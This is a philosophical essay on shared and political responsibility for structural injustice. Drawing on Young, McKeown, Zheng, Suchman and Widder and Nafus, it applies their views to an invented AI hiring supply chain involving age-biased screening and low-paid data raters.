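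Young's clearest case, in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), is about housing. Sandy, an invented single mother of two, works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping centre. A developer buys her building in the city to turn it into condominiums. She finds nothing suitable that she can afford near her job, so she puts her savings into a car and settles for a small flat 45 minutes' drive away. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which she no longer has. She may now become homeless, even though a rental agent went out of his way to help her and her old landlord did only what property owners ordinarily do.

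Young calls this an injustice rather than bad luck because it has social causes and predictably recurs. In a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housing construction, some people will always be in Sandy's position. Young acknowledges that some people will contest this, but she does not argue the point at length and assumes it for the rest of the lecture.

The raters fit this definition more easily than the rejected applicants. One biased hiring tool looks like an ordinary fault, especially since the fine-tuner knew about the gap in scores. The injustice would become structural if most large employers used similar tools, because older people would then have trouble finding work even if no employer had done anything unusual.

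### From taking part to being responsible

Young begins her argument by agreeing with the sociologist Anthony Giddens that social structures exist only in what people do. People act on existing rules and expectations, and by doing so they sustain them. Sandy herself wants to live in the suburbs partly because other people regard them as comfortable and safe, and demand from people who think as she does helps make suburban flats unaffordable for her.

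It is usually impossible to say which part of the outcome any one person caused. Affluent professionals who buy renovated flats in the city give developers a reason to convert more buildings, but nobody can show that a particular purchase led Sandy's landlord to sell. Similarly, one employer's subscription does not set the rate for rating a CV in Nairobi. (Companies in an AI supply chain do leave contracts and invoices behind, so an investigator could probably trace more there than in a housing market.)

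So Young needs another link between the participants and the injustice, and she takes it from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that we have obligations to everyone whose actions we take for granted when we act. Whether or not they think about it, someone who buys a cheap sweatshirt relies on many strangers, including managers who kept costs down by not fitting smoke detectors in the factory. O'Neill argues that it would be inconsistent to depend on these people and then deny any connection with them when they ask for fair treatment.

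Young concludes from this that people who take part in a process with unjust results share a responsibility to make those results less unjust. In the hiring chain, the employer relies on the raters whenever it ranks an applicant, and the raters' wages depend on demand from employers. Both therefore have some responsibility for how the chain works. Whether such a connection is enough to create a duty is disputed, especially for someone whose absence would leave the process unchanged.

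The conclusion places Young between two older positions on how far justice extends. John Rawls and David Miller restrict the full obligations of justice to people who share a state or a nation. Peter Singer and Peter Unger hold that we have the same obligations to everybody, however distant. Young objects to the first position because borders are morally arbitrary and people constantly deal with each other across them. But she also thinks obligations of justice require more than common humanity. On her view, an employer in Chicago owes the raters in Nairobi fair terms because its business involves them. It does not owe the same thing to equally poor people there who have no part in that business, though it may have other duties towards them.

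### Five differences from liability

Young (2006), in the full version of *Responsibility and Global Justice*, distinguishes her model from liability by five features. Her model does not single out perpetrators. It involves judging background conditions, and it is more forward-looking than backward-looking. Participants share the responsibility and can discharge it only through collective action.

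Finding one party at fault usually clears the others of liability. In Young's example, a factory manager hires thugs to beat workers. He and the thugs are guilty of crimes, but convicting them does not release the brand or its customers from responsibility for conditions across the industry. Likewise, a judgment against the fine-tuner for selling a tool it knew was uneven would still leave the employer, the model developer and the cloud company with their own responsibilities.

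Background conditions matter because liability normally treats a harm as a departure from an acceptable state, which compensation is supposed to restore. This works for a broken window, but a data worker who has only ever had badly paid, insecure work may have no acceptable state to return to. Young wants people to question practices that an industry takes for granted, such as spending heavily on advertising while paying very little for production. In the hiring chain, the equivalent might be the standard contract that disclaims all liability, or the custom of telling raters nothing about the product they help build.

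The model is forward-looking because structural injustice is ongoing. The harm from an oil tanker spill has an end point, after which people can ask who should pay, while low pay for garment workers continues from one season to the next. Young calls the contrast with liability a difference of emphasis, since liability can also deter future wrongs, and reformers have to study the past to understand how a process came to work as it does. They do this to find out where to intervene, and they don't need to convict anyone.

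This view has a large practical advantage for the rejected applicants. The woman of fifty-four could not prove that the age gap had kept her off the shortlist. But nobody needs that proof to show that the employer and its suppliers should change the tool, because the effect on older applicants as a group is clear. The disadvantage is that she still does not get her lost wages.

Young takes her account of shared responsibility from the philosopher Larry May, who distinguishes it from collective responsibility. A corporation can be collectively responsible without any particular employee being responsible. When people share responsibility, each of them personally has part of it, even though nobody can measure the parts. Because the responsibility falls on the members of an AI supply chain, Young's account does not require the chain itself to be the kind of group that can be responsible.

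The responsibility requires collective action because most participants can do little alone. A single shopper who stops buying sweatshop clothes will not change conditions for the workers who make them. Young therefore describes the responsibility as political, in a broad sense that includes persuading others and organising with them as well as working through the state. An employer that quietly changed vendors would not have fulfilled this responsibility. Several large employers might make a difference if they jointly refused to buy tools from any vendor that would not publish both its results by age and its raters' pay.

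Young's claim that *only* collective action can fulfil this responsibility seems too strong for powerful companies. A model developer that buys a large share of a contractor's work could raise the raters' pay on its own, by paying the contractor more and checking that the money reaches them. Young might answer that competitors would then undercut the developer. That is often true, but it depends on the market and does not follow from the nature of the responsibility.

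In the earlier lecture, Young's list of features was slightly different and included discretion. A person fulfils a duty in the strict sense by doing a specified action. People with a responsibility in Young's sense have an outcome to pursue but judge for themselves how to pursue it, so "duty to reform" is a looser use of "duty" than hers. Discretion makes sense when nobody knows in advance which reforms will work, but it also makes it hard to say when somebody has done too little.

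### Why liability stays

Young wrote repeatedly that her model should supplement liability. She held that factory owners who break labour law deserve punishment, and that governments that fail to enforce the law and landlords who discriminate deserve blame. So on her view, the fine-tuner that concealed the age gap could owe compensation for what it did and also share the wider responsibility for how companies build and sell hiring tools.

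Young was much more reluctant to blame participants who follow accepted rules, partly because blame requires showing what each person caused, which she thought was usually impossible in these cases. She also thought blame was bad politics, because people who are accused tend to look for an excuse or for somebody else to accuse, and in a structural injustice they can easily find both. She cites the political theorists William Connolly and Melissa Orlie on the resentment that blame produces, but no research on whether companies or consumers do more when activists avoid blaming them. Other philosophers think she was too lenient toward the powerful.

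### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

If everyone in a supply chain shares responsibility, each participant still has to work out what to do. Most people also take part in many unjust processes at once, and Young told an audience at Carnegie Council that people needed help deciding where to put their energies because "one cannot do everything about all things". Her answer is a set of considerations that she calls parameters of reasoning. In the 2003 lecture, they were connection, power, privilege and interest. Carnegie Council's summary of her talk there, *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), shows that by the following year she had made connection the basis of the whole model and added collective ability to the list.

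Power is the influence over an unjust process that comes with a person's or organisation's position in it. Young advises those who cannot respond to every injustice to concentrate on the ones where they have the most influence. In the hiring chain, a large employer or a model developer has far more power than a recruiter or a rater. But she recognises that powerful organisations often benefit from things as they are, so people with less power have a responsibility to put pressure on them.

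Privilege means benefiting from the structure, whether or not one has any power over it. Affluent home buyers have plenty of choice in the housing market, but as individuals they can't change how it works. Young argues that they still have a special responsibility to contribute to reform because they can adapt to change without serious hardship. A younger applicant who reached the recruiter because of the age gap has privilege in this sense. So do people who get cheap AI services partly because data workers earn little, though no single user could raise a data worker's pay.

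Interest is a stake in keeping or changing the structure. Those who suffer the injustice have the greatest stake in change, so Young includes them among the people who share responsibility, though she does not suggest that they caused it. She argues that garment workers, for example, often know more than anyone else about where the injustice comes from and what a proposed reform would do. She cites research on factory inspections which found that schemes run by employers without meaningful worker involvement were often useless and sometimes harmful. She adds that where employers or governments suppress unions, workers can act only with outside help.

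People have collective ability when they can draw on a group that is already organised, even if they are neither powerful nor privileged. Young describes how students on hundreds of American campuses demanded in 1999 and 2000 that their universities join an independent organisation to monitor clothing factories overseas. The students had almost no influence as shoppers, but they had a good deal more as members of universities that sold branded sportswear. A trade union at the employer in the hiring example, or a professional association of recruiters, might be in a similar position. In the 2006 article, Young warns against always choosing the issue that is easiest to organise around, since the ease may be a sign that the action will not change much.

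These parameters guide deliberation but do not settle it. Young assigns them no weights, and they often conflict. A rater has a strong interest in change but very little power, while a cloud company may have a lot of power but little interest in change. Assigning definite shares of the burden therefore requires further principles.

Another gap is that an employee may accept that she shares responsibility but find nobody inside the company to take it up with. At the 2004 talk, a woman who worked for IBM said that she knew of no part of the company that dealt with injustices in production, and guessed that the task fell to the staff who looked after the brand's image. Young replied that some corporations had ethics offices with a similar function, but that most of the pressure came from outside. Dennis Thompson's proposal to name an overseer in advance would help close this gap.

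### Applications to AI

Most philosophers who have applied Young's ideas to AI have written about biased outputs. In "AI and Structural Injustice" (2022), Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim recommend the concept of structural injustice as a foundation for governing AI. They argue that every individual and organisation has some responsibility to address such injustice in future, even if none of them is responsible for its existence. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in "Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice" (2022) that the usual mathematical measures of fairness come from theories about distributing goods, and so overlook the social processes that produce inequality. Both papers concentrate on what algorithms do to the people they classify rather than on the labour behind the algorithms.

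Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, go furthest in saying what participants should do. They call an AI system biased, and treat the bias as a structural injustice, whenever the system combines with other features of society to make existing inequalities worse. By this definition, a hospital's AI system could be biased even if it performed equally well for every group, for instance if only wealthy hospitals could afford it. They assign responsibility to everyone from chief executives and engineers to governments and members of the public who use AI services or passively leave decisions to others, and this last group seems to include almost everyone.

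Their recommendations follow the four stages of developing an AI system for health care:

| Stage | Recommended action | Problem that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Study existing inequalities, involve marginalised groups in the choice, and check where resources go | In the United States, cystic fibrosis gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people |
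| Preparing the data | Check that the data represent all groups without built-in prejudice, and question the standard that defines a right answer | A widely used algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because its designers measured need by past spending |
| Building and validating the model | Examine the social meaning of the inputs, and let diverse groups help to choose the measure of performance | A calculator for births after a caesarean used race as an input and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances of success |
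| Deployment and monitoring | Check that the patients match the intended use, then keep measuring effects and make adjustments | Hospitals with few doctors may have to rely on a system's diagnoses however well it performs |

One of their examples suggests that the advice on data can work. People from disadvantaged groups report more pain from knee arthritis than their X-rays would lead doctors to expect. Emma Pierson and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the clinical guidelines for reading the X-rays were based mostly on studies of white British patients. They trained a system on X-rays from a diverse group to predict the patients' own reports of pain rather than doctors' assessments. Its predictions explained much more of the difference in pain than those assessments did, which showed that the X-rays contained relevant information that doctors following the guidelines had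 missed.

In the hiring example, continued monitoring would have revealed what happened when the employer raised the pass mark to 80. But Lin and Chen arrange their list by stage of development rather than by organisation, so it does not settle whether the employer or the fine-tuner should do the monitoring. They use Young's parameters to say that technology executives and governments have the most power, which does little to help divide responsibility between two companies in the middle of a chain.

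They also do not deal with injustice to people inside the chain. They treat labelling as a possible source of error, and the labellers in their main example are eye specialists who grade photographs of the retina. Applied to the hiring tool, their advice would lead someone to ask whether the raters in Nairobi undervalue older candidates, but not what the raters earn. Young's model does not require this omission, since her own main example was about workers.

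Jude Browne's book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2024) applies Young's thinking to AI and to reproductive and genetic technologies. Browne is mostly interested in political institutions, and wants public bodies to work with forums of ordinary citizens to deal with effects that no individual can be blamed for. She focuses on the structural impact of new technologies on society rather than on working conditions along the supply chain.

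Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the supply chain. She finds the working conditions of data annotators, especially in East Africa and South-East Asia, strikingly similar to those of the garment workers Young describes. The annotators work long hours on very short contracts, under constant surveillance, for pay at or below subsistence level. She also discusses warehouse staff whose pace of work is controlled by AI systems, data-centre workers on insecure contracts, and the water and energy that data centres consume. She treats biased data as one injustice among several.

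Buddeberg takes almost all of this evidence from one book, *Feeding the Machine* (2024), in which James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant report years of field research. Similar working conditions also do not prove that the same process produces them. Her best evidence for a shared process is that annotation needs little infrastructure, so clients can easily replace one group of workers with another anywhere in the world. A contractor that raised its rates could lose its clients even faster than a clothing factory could, because a clothing buyer would have to find another factory with sewing machines.

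Buddeberg also argues that reform is harder in AI than in the clothing industry. Most people in rich countries could buy fewer clothes without hardship, but they can hardly avoid AI now that it is so widespread, so a consumer boycott is less promising. Shoppers know that somebody sewed their shirts, whereas few users of AI know how much human work went into it. The companies that control the infrastructure are also exceptionally rich, and some have considerable influence over public debate. Buddeberg is not optimistic about the outcome, but she argues that the duty to oppose injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success. She looks first to workers organising across borders, with support from civil society and stronger laws, as *Feeding the Machine* does.

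Her most useful addition to Young comes from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all members of a community of communication share responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. Since nobody in the hiring chain had the job of counting results by age, each company could truthfully say that it had neglected no task of its own. On Apel's view that would not be a complete defence, because the companies already shared a responsibility to make sure that someone had that job.

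Buddeberg also reports that AI companies deliberately hide the human labour behind their products, partly to protect their reputations. This fits Young's model rather badly. She withheld blame from people who contribute to injustice by following ordinary rules, often without thinking about it, whereas a company that conceals its workers' conditions has evidently thought about them.

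## The view that the powerful can be blamed

The political theorist Maeve McKeown keeps Young's model for ordinary participants but argues that the powerful are often to blame for structural injustice. Some could end it but do not, and others keep it going because they gain from it. She develops this view in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024) and at greater length in her book *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024).

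### Room to act otherwise

McKeown first disagrees with Young about what a social structure is. She argues that Young obscures differences in power by treating structures as existing only in what people do. She prefers the critical realism of the sociologist Margaret Archer, which holds that structures exist before the people now acting within them and can outlast them. A boss can dismiss an employee because the organisation attached that power to the boss's position before either of them took their job. Positions also bring interests, so a landlord gains from high rents whether or not he is greedy.

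Archer describes change as a cycle. People inherit a structure, act within it, and together produce a new one that is rarely what any of them wanted. The structure doesn't force anybody to act in a particular way, but some choices have worse consequences than others. If Sandy, Young's invented tenant, campaigns for tenants' rights, she risks a bad reference and perhaps her next flat. Her landlord could charge less rent and lose only some income. McKeown borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "elbow room" for the greater freedom of powerful agents.

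This kind of power depends on third parties. McKeown takes this point from Thomas Wartenberg, who gives the example of a teacher grading students. The grade matters because parents, universities and employers act on it, and their expectations constrain the teacher too. Wartenberg calls such a supporting group a social alignment. In the hiring chain, the contractor's power over the raters in Nairobi depends partly on clients who buy the ratings without asking about pay. The raters could try to win those clients over, form a union, or find the same income elsewhere.

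### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice by what people could foresee, what powerful agents could do about it, and what those agents want:

| Kind | Could people foresee it? | Could powerful agents remedy it? | Do they want it to continue? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No | Climate change, as a possible case |
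| Avoidable | Yes | Yes, but they do not | Not necessarily | Lack of decent housing |
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes, but they do not | Yes, because they benefit | Sweatshops |

McKeown calls Sandy's predicament avoidable, drawing on Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have a lawyer, but only 10% of tenants do. A programme in the South Bronx gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Some of those families might have kept their homes anyway, but the result suggests that a government could greatly reduce evictions if it wanted to.

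McKeown considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice because clothing multinationals work to preserve them. The companies lobby governments, set their own industry's standards, adopt lax codes of conduct and manipulate consumers. These efforts sometimes fail because other people's actions get in the way. McKeown thinks an attempt to perpetuate an injustice may deserve blame even when it fails.

She doubts whether any pure cases exist. She suggests climate change as a possible one because stopping it may require a different economic system, though she adds that some states and companies may be to blame for making it worse. The example is awkward because her definition of a pure injustice requires that nobody could foresee it, and scientists have foreseen climate change for decades. An injustice that everyone can foresee but no agent can remedy fits none of the three kinds. A company that defends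 itself by citing competition is claiming to be caught in such an injustice.

Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?*, objects that McKeown never analyses intention, although the typology depends on what powerful agents intend. He also worries that an injustice with a culprit who intended it is personal after all, so the idea of structural injustice is no longer distinctive. Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, holds that a structural injustice by definition cannot be traced to particular agents, and prefers to ask when it turns into an injustice with somebody at fault. The label matters little for the raters, because a company that keeps their pay low on purpose wrongs them whatever philosophers call the injustice. Bufacchi's objection about intention is more serious, because a critic who calls an injustice deliberate is accusing somebody of intending it.

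### Whom McKeown blames

Powerful agents in avoidable and deliberate cases meet the usual conditions for blame, because they know about the harm, or easily could, and can reduce it. McKeown therefore assigns them moral responsibility, meaning that they can be at fault. Other participants have only political responsibility, Young's forward-looking duty to work with others for reform.

According to Ilha's (2025) review of her book, McKeown excuses ordinary people for reproducing injustice. They do so either inadvertently, because they think following the accepted rules is right, or because they have no workable alternative. Nadia, a recent graduate in one of McKeown's examples, needs presentable clothes for a job interview and can afford them only at a shop that buys from sweatshops. She needs the job to live, so McKeown doesn't blame her. The recruiter in the hiring chain has a similar excuse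 if her employer requires her to use the tool.

McKeown holds that a corporation can itself be guilty, separately from the people who work for it, and can remain guilty after they are gone. Her example, as reported by Ilha, is Lloyd's of London, which decided in 2020 to apologise and pay reparations for its part in the slave trade. By the same reasoning, replacing its managers would not free a model developer from blame for how it treated data workers.

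McKeown asks ordinary participants for political solidarity, and thinks the people who suffer the injustice should guide it. *Political Responsibility and the Forms of Solidarity* (Owen, 2024) discusses her example of United Students Against Sweatshops, an American group that works directly with garment workers and their unions. The wider American movement has generally avoided boycotts because the workers wanted to keep their jobs. Owen suggests that sweatshop workers might have a qualified veto over the movement's decisions, since they would suffer most if a well-meant campaign went wrong. Recruiters who wanted to help the raters in Nairobi would have the same reason to consult them before demanding that the employer drop the tool.

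### The dispute over blame

Young expected blame to make people defensive and lead them to look for someone else to accuse. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, reply that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed companies such as Nike. Ordinary citizens wore the shoes and saw the advertisements, so the accusation gave them a reason to act. Barry and Ferracioli suspect that severe poverty receives less attention partly because it has no such obvious culprit. They concede that blame may antagonise powerful agents in other cases. Their evidence is their interpretation of one movement, but Young had no better evidence for her prediction.

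Both sides may be right about different people. If activists accuse the recruiter of exploiting raters in Nairobi, she can truthfully answer that she did not choose the tool, and she will probably resent the accusation. The model developer's managers may be just as resentful, but they have customers to keep and can change a contract. Young's warning is therefore a good reason not to blame the recruiter but a rather weak reason to spare the developer. It also concerns only the effects of blaming people, and someone can deserve blame even when voicing it would do no good.

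The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a different objection in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*. She argues that a person who ought to take up a responsibility and lets the time for it pass is guilty of neglecting it. Young wrote that people have this responsibility "always now", which suggests that it never turns into guilt about the past. But Young also accepted that we can criticise people for doing too little, and few of them would notice much difference between that and blame.

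Barry and Ferracioli add that a purely forward-looking responsibility gives people little incentive to act, since a company that ignores the raters this year can't be blamed for it next year. Such a responsibility also seems unfair to those who behaved better. Barry and Ferracioli imagine a country that cannot afford to improve working conditions because it wasted its money on military spending, and then expects more prudent countries to pay a larger share. Similarly, a fine-tuner that spent its whole budget on advertising could say that it cannot afford to test for age bias and expect other companies to pay more.

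Nussbaum's argument seems right, because a duty that people could neglect forever without being at fault would hardly be a duty. But their fault is the neglect, which is usually less serious than causing the injustice. An employer that never asked about the raters has failed to help reform the supply chain, but it did not necessarily make the raters poor.

We must also be able to tell when someone has neglected the duty. If the model developer promised to inspect the contractor by June and did not, the failure is obvious. Young's account of responsibility lets people choose which injustices to work on, so a recruiter who did nothing for data workers may have met her responsibility by campaigning for affordable housing. Only someone who did nothing about any injustice for years would clearly be at fault. According to Ilha, McKeown would not blame even this person, because McKeown thinks people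 have to learn how to take part in collective action. That is a fair reason to excuse beginners, but it becomes less convincing the longer someone has had to learn.

### Minerals, data work and benchmarks

In the master's thesis *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* (University of Twente, 2025), Deepshikha Sharma applies McKeown's typology to the materials and labour behind AI. Sharma classes mineral extraction for AI as an avoidable injustice, because years of reporting on mining have made its harms foreseeable. Sharma considers the exploitation of labour deliberate, because powerful companies maintain arrangements that profit them and encourage other firms to follow the same rules. Sharma finds power concentrated downstream of the mines and the data workers, in multinationals such as Amazon and Google, and holds these companies morally responsible. Sharma also suggests using less AI,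 and smaller systems.

How mining is classified depends on whether somebody can change how the mines operate, as well as on whether the harm is foreseeable. AI companies mostly get their minerals inside chips and other equipment, after several intermediaries, and makers of cars and phones buy many of the same materials. AI companies therefore probably have less influence over a mine than over a labelling contractor they hire directly.

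The charge about labour is harder to prove. A company can knowingly profit from low pay without doing anything to keep pay low, and on McKeown's definitions that would be an avoidable injustice rather than a deliberate one. The concealment Buddeberg reports is some evidence for Sharma's stronger claim, because it protects the arrangement from people who might object. The evidence would be stronger if the companies also resisted attempts to raise pay.

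In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply the typology to AI evaluation. A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, used to rank AI systems. High scores bring a laboratory prestige, trust and influence, so researchers have strong reasons to work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Branford and Kraft argue that this favours rich companies and pushes aside researchers who work on, for example, less widely used languages. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. Many people who write and label test items also have low and unstable pay.

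Branford and Kraft call this injustice avoidable, because the harms are now foreseeable and the most influential companies could change the system. Well-funded laboratories increasingly create the most popular benchmarks, which is one reason to believe the claim about influence. Such a laboratory could publish tests that cover more languages, although it could not by itself stop customers from caring about rankings. The injustice still looks pure in some respects, since nobody designed the race for high scores and most researchers probably want good tests. Branford and Kraft give the powerful companies a greater share of the responsibility for improvement, without calling every researcher blameworthy. This position is milder than McKeown's charge of fault and fairly close to Young's view.

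Some of the conduct they describe is easier to blame. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created, and then advertised its o3 model's results on it. The two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the model's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. A critic can object to these decisions without a theory of structural injustice, because identifiable people made them.

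### The excuse of competition

Suppose the model developer in the hiring chain also buys ratings of chatbot answers from the Nairobi contractor. It admits the raters earn too little but says competition leaves it no choice, because paying more would force it to raise its prices and customers would move to a rival. This is a better excuse than saying someone else would have done it anyway, because the developer is claiming that acting well would ruin the company. McKeown's avoidable category requires the ability to remedy the injustice, and if the claim is true, the developer lacks that ability.

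On McKeown's view, structures make some options harder to take without dictating choices, so whether the developer can be blamed depends heavily on how much a pay rise would cost. Her definitions set no limit on that cost. For liability, Barry and Ferracioli suggest that an agent who helps to sustain unjust rules is liable only if it can find out about reforms and act on them without great sacrifice. The developer's accounts would show whether it meets this condition. As an invented example, suppose it has revenue of $5 billion a year and $10 million of its spending reaches the raters. Doubling their pay would cost another $10 million, or 0.2% of revenue. If customers paid for all of it, a $20 subscription would rise by four cents.

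The fine-tuner might have a much better case. Suppose it earns $100,000 in profit on $2 million in revenue, and $300,000 of its spending reaches raters. Doubling their pay would cost three times its profit, or require it to raise prices by 15%. So an excuse that is false for a large company can be true for a small one that uses the same contractor.

A critic could also look for rivals that pay more and have kept their customers, or for larger cost increases that the developer has absorbed. If its computing bill rose by $200 million last year and it stayed in business, it could have paid the raters $10 million more. The developer may reply that it needed the computing, but it would then be admitting that it could afford the pay rise and preferred to spend the money on something else.

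In some markets, even a small price rise might drive customers away. A developer there cannot raise pay alone, but several developers might do it together, or a legislature could set a minimum rate. A company that dislikes this competitive pressure should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals. Its lobbying is therefore unusually good evidence of whether its excuse is sincere. Campaigning for a minimum rate makes the excuse more believable, while campaigning against one largely discredits it, unless the company both shows that the rule would exempt foreign rivals or hurt the raters and supports a better alternative.

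Opposition to such a rule may also suggest that the developer upholds the structure on purpose. But Bufacchi cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguishes what a person intends from side effects that she foresees and does not want. One way to tell them apart is to see what the developer does when the supposed side effect starts to disappear. Suppose the raters form a union and win higher pay. A developer that had merely tolerated their weakness would probably complain and pay the new rate, while one that depended on it might move the work to a contractor without a union. One move could be an ordinary search for a lower price, but that explanation becomes hard to believe if the developer leaves every time workers organise.

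Contracts and internal documents could provide more direct evidence. A memo in which the developer calculates the cost of a pay rise and rejects it would show that it knew it had a choice, and one recommending a city because workers there cannot organise would show intent. Bufacchi also endorses Keith Dowding's definition of social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. This definition suggests looking at what the developer does to its suppliers. If it pays the contractor a bonus for cutting wages, or threatens to leave the country when the government proposes a higher minimum wage, it adds to the pressure it cites as an excuse.

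Outsiders can often find out pay rates, changes of contractor and some lobbying, but they will rarely see internal memos unless a court orders their disclosure or an employee leaks them. So it will usually be harder to show that a developer kept its raters weak on purpose than to show that it could have paid them more.

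## The view that duties follow roles

A critic can identify the duties that come with a company's role without finding out what it knew or what it could have afforded, which blaming the company would require. A lifeguard has to watch the swimmers because that is her job, even if she did nothing to put them in danger. Some philosophers think that responsibility for unjust structures works in a similar way. European lawmakers have applied a related idea to AI by giving different duties to companies that train a model, build a product on it or use the product.

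### Being good at one's job

In *What is My Role in Changing the System?* (2018), the philosopher Robin Zheng offers a theory of roles as an improvement on Young's model. A social role is a set of expectations about what someone will probably do and what she ought to do, based on her relationships with other people. People maintain these expectations through rewards and penalties. A teacher, for example, has relationships with students, parents, the school principal and a union, and each brings its own expectations. These expectations never settle every detail, so each teacher forms her own idea of what a good teacher does, which Zheng calls a role-ideal.

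The argument for responsibility is that structures consist of people performing their roles, so anyone who performs a role is part of the structure and shares accountability for it, even if her own conduct makes no difference to the outcome. Zheng thinks Young made responsibility depend too much on causal contributions, which people can easily deny. The recruiter in the hiring example may be right that the employer would reject the same applicants without her, but her daily work is still part of the hiring system.

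On this view, people change a structure by pushing the boundaries of their roles. When professors sign an open letter, a sympathetic dean can more easily act on it. In the hiring chain, an engineer at the fine-tuner could ask the sales staff what pass marks customers use, and a purchasing manager at the employer could ask for results by age before renewing the subscription. Either request would be normal for someone in that job, but it would change what the other side expects to have to provide. Zheng argues that reform needs this kind of pressure throughout a system, because when only one part changes, the other parts tend to undo the change.

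This gives Zheng an answer to people who say that fighting injustice is not their job. Their job is to perform their role well, which includes asking what the role is for and how it could serve that purpose better. The answer also limits what they can be morally required to do. A teacher isn't expected to process the untested rape kits waiting in hospitals, because that task belongs to other roles. She does the work she would have done anyway, but considers injustice when deciding how to do it. This guidance is more specific than Young's four parameters, from which the recruiter could learn that she has little power but not what to do at work.

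The theory also permits criticism without blame. A school can require a teacher to broaden her reading list even if she was not at fault for the old one. In *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*, Zheng distinguishes criticism that aims to improve someone's conduct from criticism that passes judgement on it. A manager could therefore tell an engineer to start testing results by age without implying that the engineer had done wrong before.

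An obvious objection is that some roles, such as slave-owner, are unjust in themselves, so no one should aim to perform them well. Zheng replies that being good in such a role may mean working to abolish it. This stretches the word "good" a long way, because a slave-owner who frees everyone has given up the role rather than performed it well. But most institutions also profess wider values that their members can appeal to. A whistleblower at an intelligence agency, for example, may say that she is defending the principles the agency swore to protect.

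A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about what a good engineer or a good citizen does. Zheng accepts that the theory does not settle these disagreements and says it only obliges people to take part in them. In practice, what people are expected to do then depends largely on whose idea of the job prevails.

### Answering for a partial view

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years inside a large technology company, criticises "design from nowhere" in *Located accountabilities in technology production* (2002). In this kind of design, designers deliver finished products to users they never meet and ignore their own place in the arrangement. Suchman borrows from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway the idea that people see the world from particular positions, so each person's view is partial, and they are answerable for it because it is their own. Located accountability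 means recognising one's position among the people who make and use a system, taking responsibility for one's part, and giving up the illusion of controlling the whole.

Assigning duties by role suits a supply chain in which no company can see more than one or two steps away. Under this view, a model developer does not have to foresee every use of its model, but its responsibility can extend beyond what it knows.

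Suchman's best example concerns work much like the rating of CVs. Her team was designing software at a law firm where temporary staff coded thousands of documents for a database. The firm's lawyers described the coding as mindless labour, suitable for automation or outsourcing, but they seldom visited the floor where the coders worked. Her team did, and found that the work took much interpretation and judgement. The director of technology told the team that senior managers were considering sending the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the coders' supervisor. They kept the secret, but they checked with the supervisor what they planned to report about her staff, and used their presentation to argue that the firm would lose something valuable by outsourcing. The coders still had their jobs when the project ended, though the coders had also found ways to cut costs themselves.

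The team took responsibility for what it had seen, namely that the lawyers were wrong about the work, but it is less clear that it did so for what it had been told. The supervisor had an obvious interest in knowing about the plan, but the team's relationship with the management made it harder to tell her. People's positions can let them see a wrong and also give them reasons to keep quiet about it.

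### Modules and other people's problems

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with the harm was someone else's job.

Widder and Nafus emphasise modularity as an explanation. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into self-contained parts, or modules, and hidden each module's inner workings so that others can use it without understanding them. This makes the work easy to divide, and it also gives engineers a respectable professional reason not to look beyond their own part.

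A university researcher had developed a general way to make models more accurate, with potentially endless uses, and saw no particular misuse to worry about. An engineer further downstream, who had built translation demonstrations from existing components, expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. Closer still to the users, the technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers. Each of them could hold someone else responsible, in the technical lead's case colleagues at his own company.

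Ordinary work pressures had the same effect. One participant had no time for ethical questions in his normal week because nobody above him had asked him to consider them. Some teams gave their ethics forms to contractors. Another participant knew all his current clients but did not expect to keep track of what they did if he had 10,000.

In one of the exceptions, a client asked a team to track garment workers on video. An engineer who watched the footage saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report them as idle when they took a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. She may have been the only one who had looked at the footage, so the division of labour could easily have hidden the problem from everyone.

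Widder and Nafus found participants partly through their own contacts, and all but one were men, so the interviews show how some engineers reason but not how many reason this way. Even so, the interviews raise a problem for Zheng. These engineers already believed that good engineering meant staying inside their module. Urging them to do their jobs better might only make them stay there more conscientiously, unless someone first changes their idea of the job.

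Widder and Nafus describe three ways to do this. The least disruptive keeps the modules but attaches a document to each model, in which every company records what it knows about the model's limits and uses. Managers would decide who fills in which part. This would be fairly easy to introduce, but people affected by the model would still have no say.

A more ambitious approach strengthens the connections between companies. Customers would routinely ask whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether labellers had earned an appropriate wage. Suppliers could make misuse harder, even if they could not prevent it entirely. For example, one participant's team had removed tools that made it too easy to turn face-detection software into software for identifying people.

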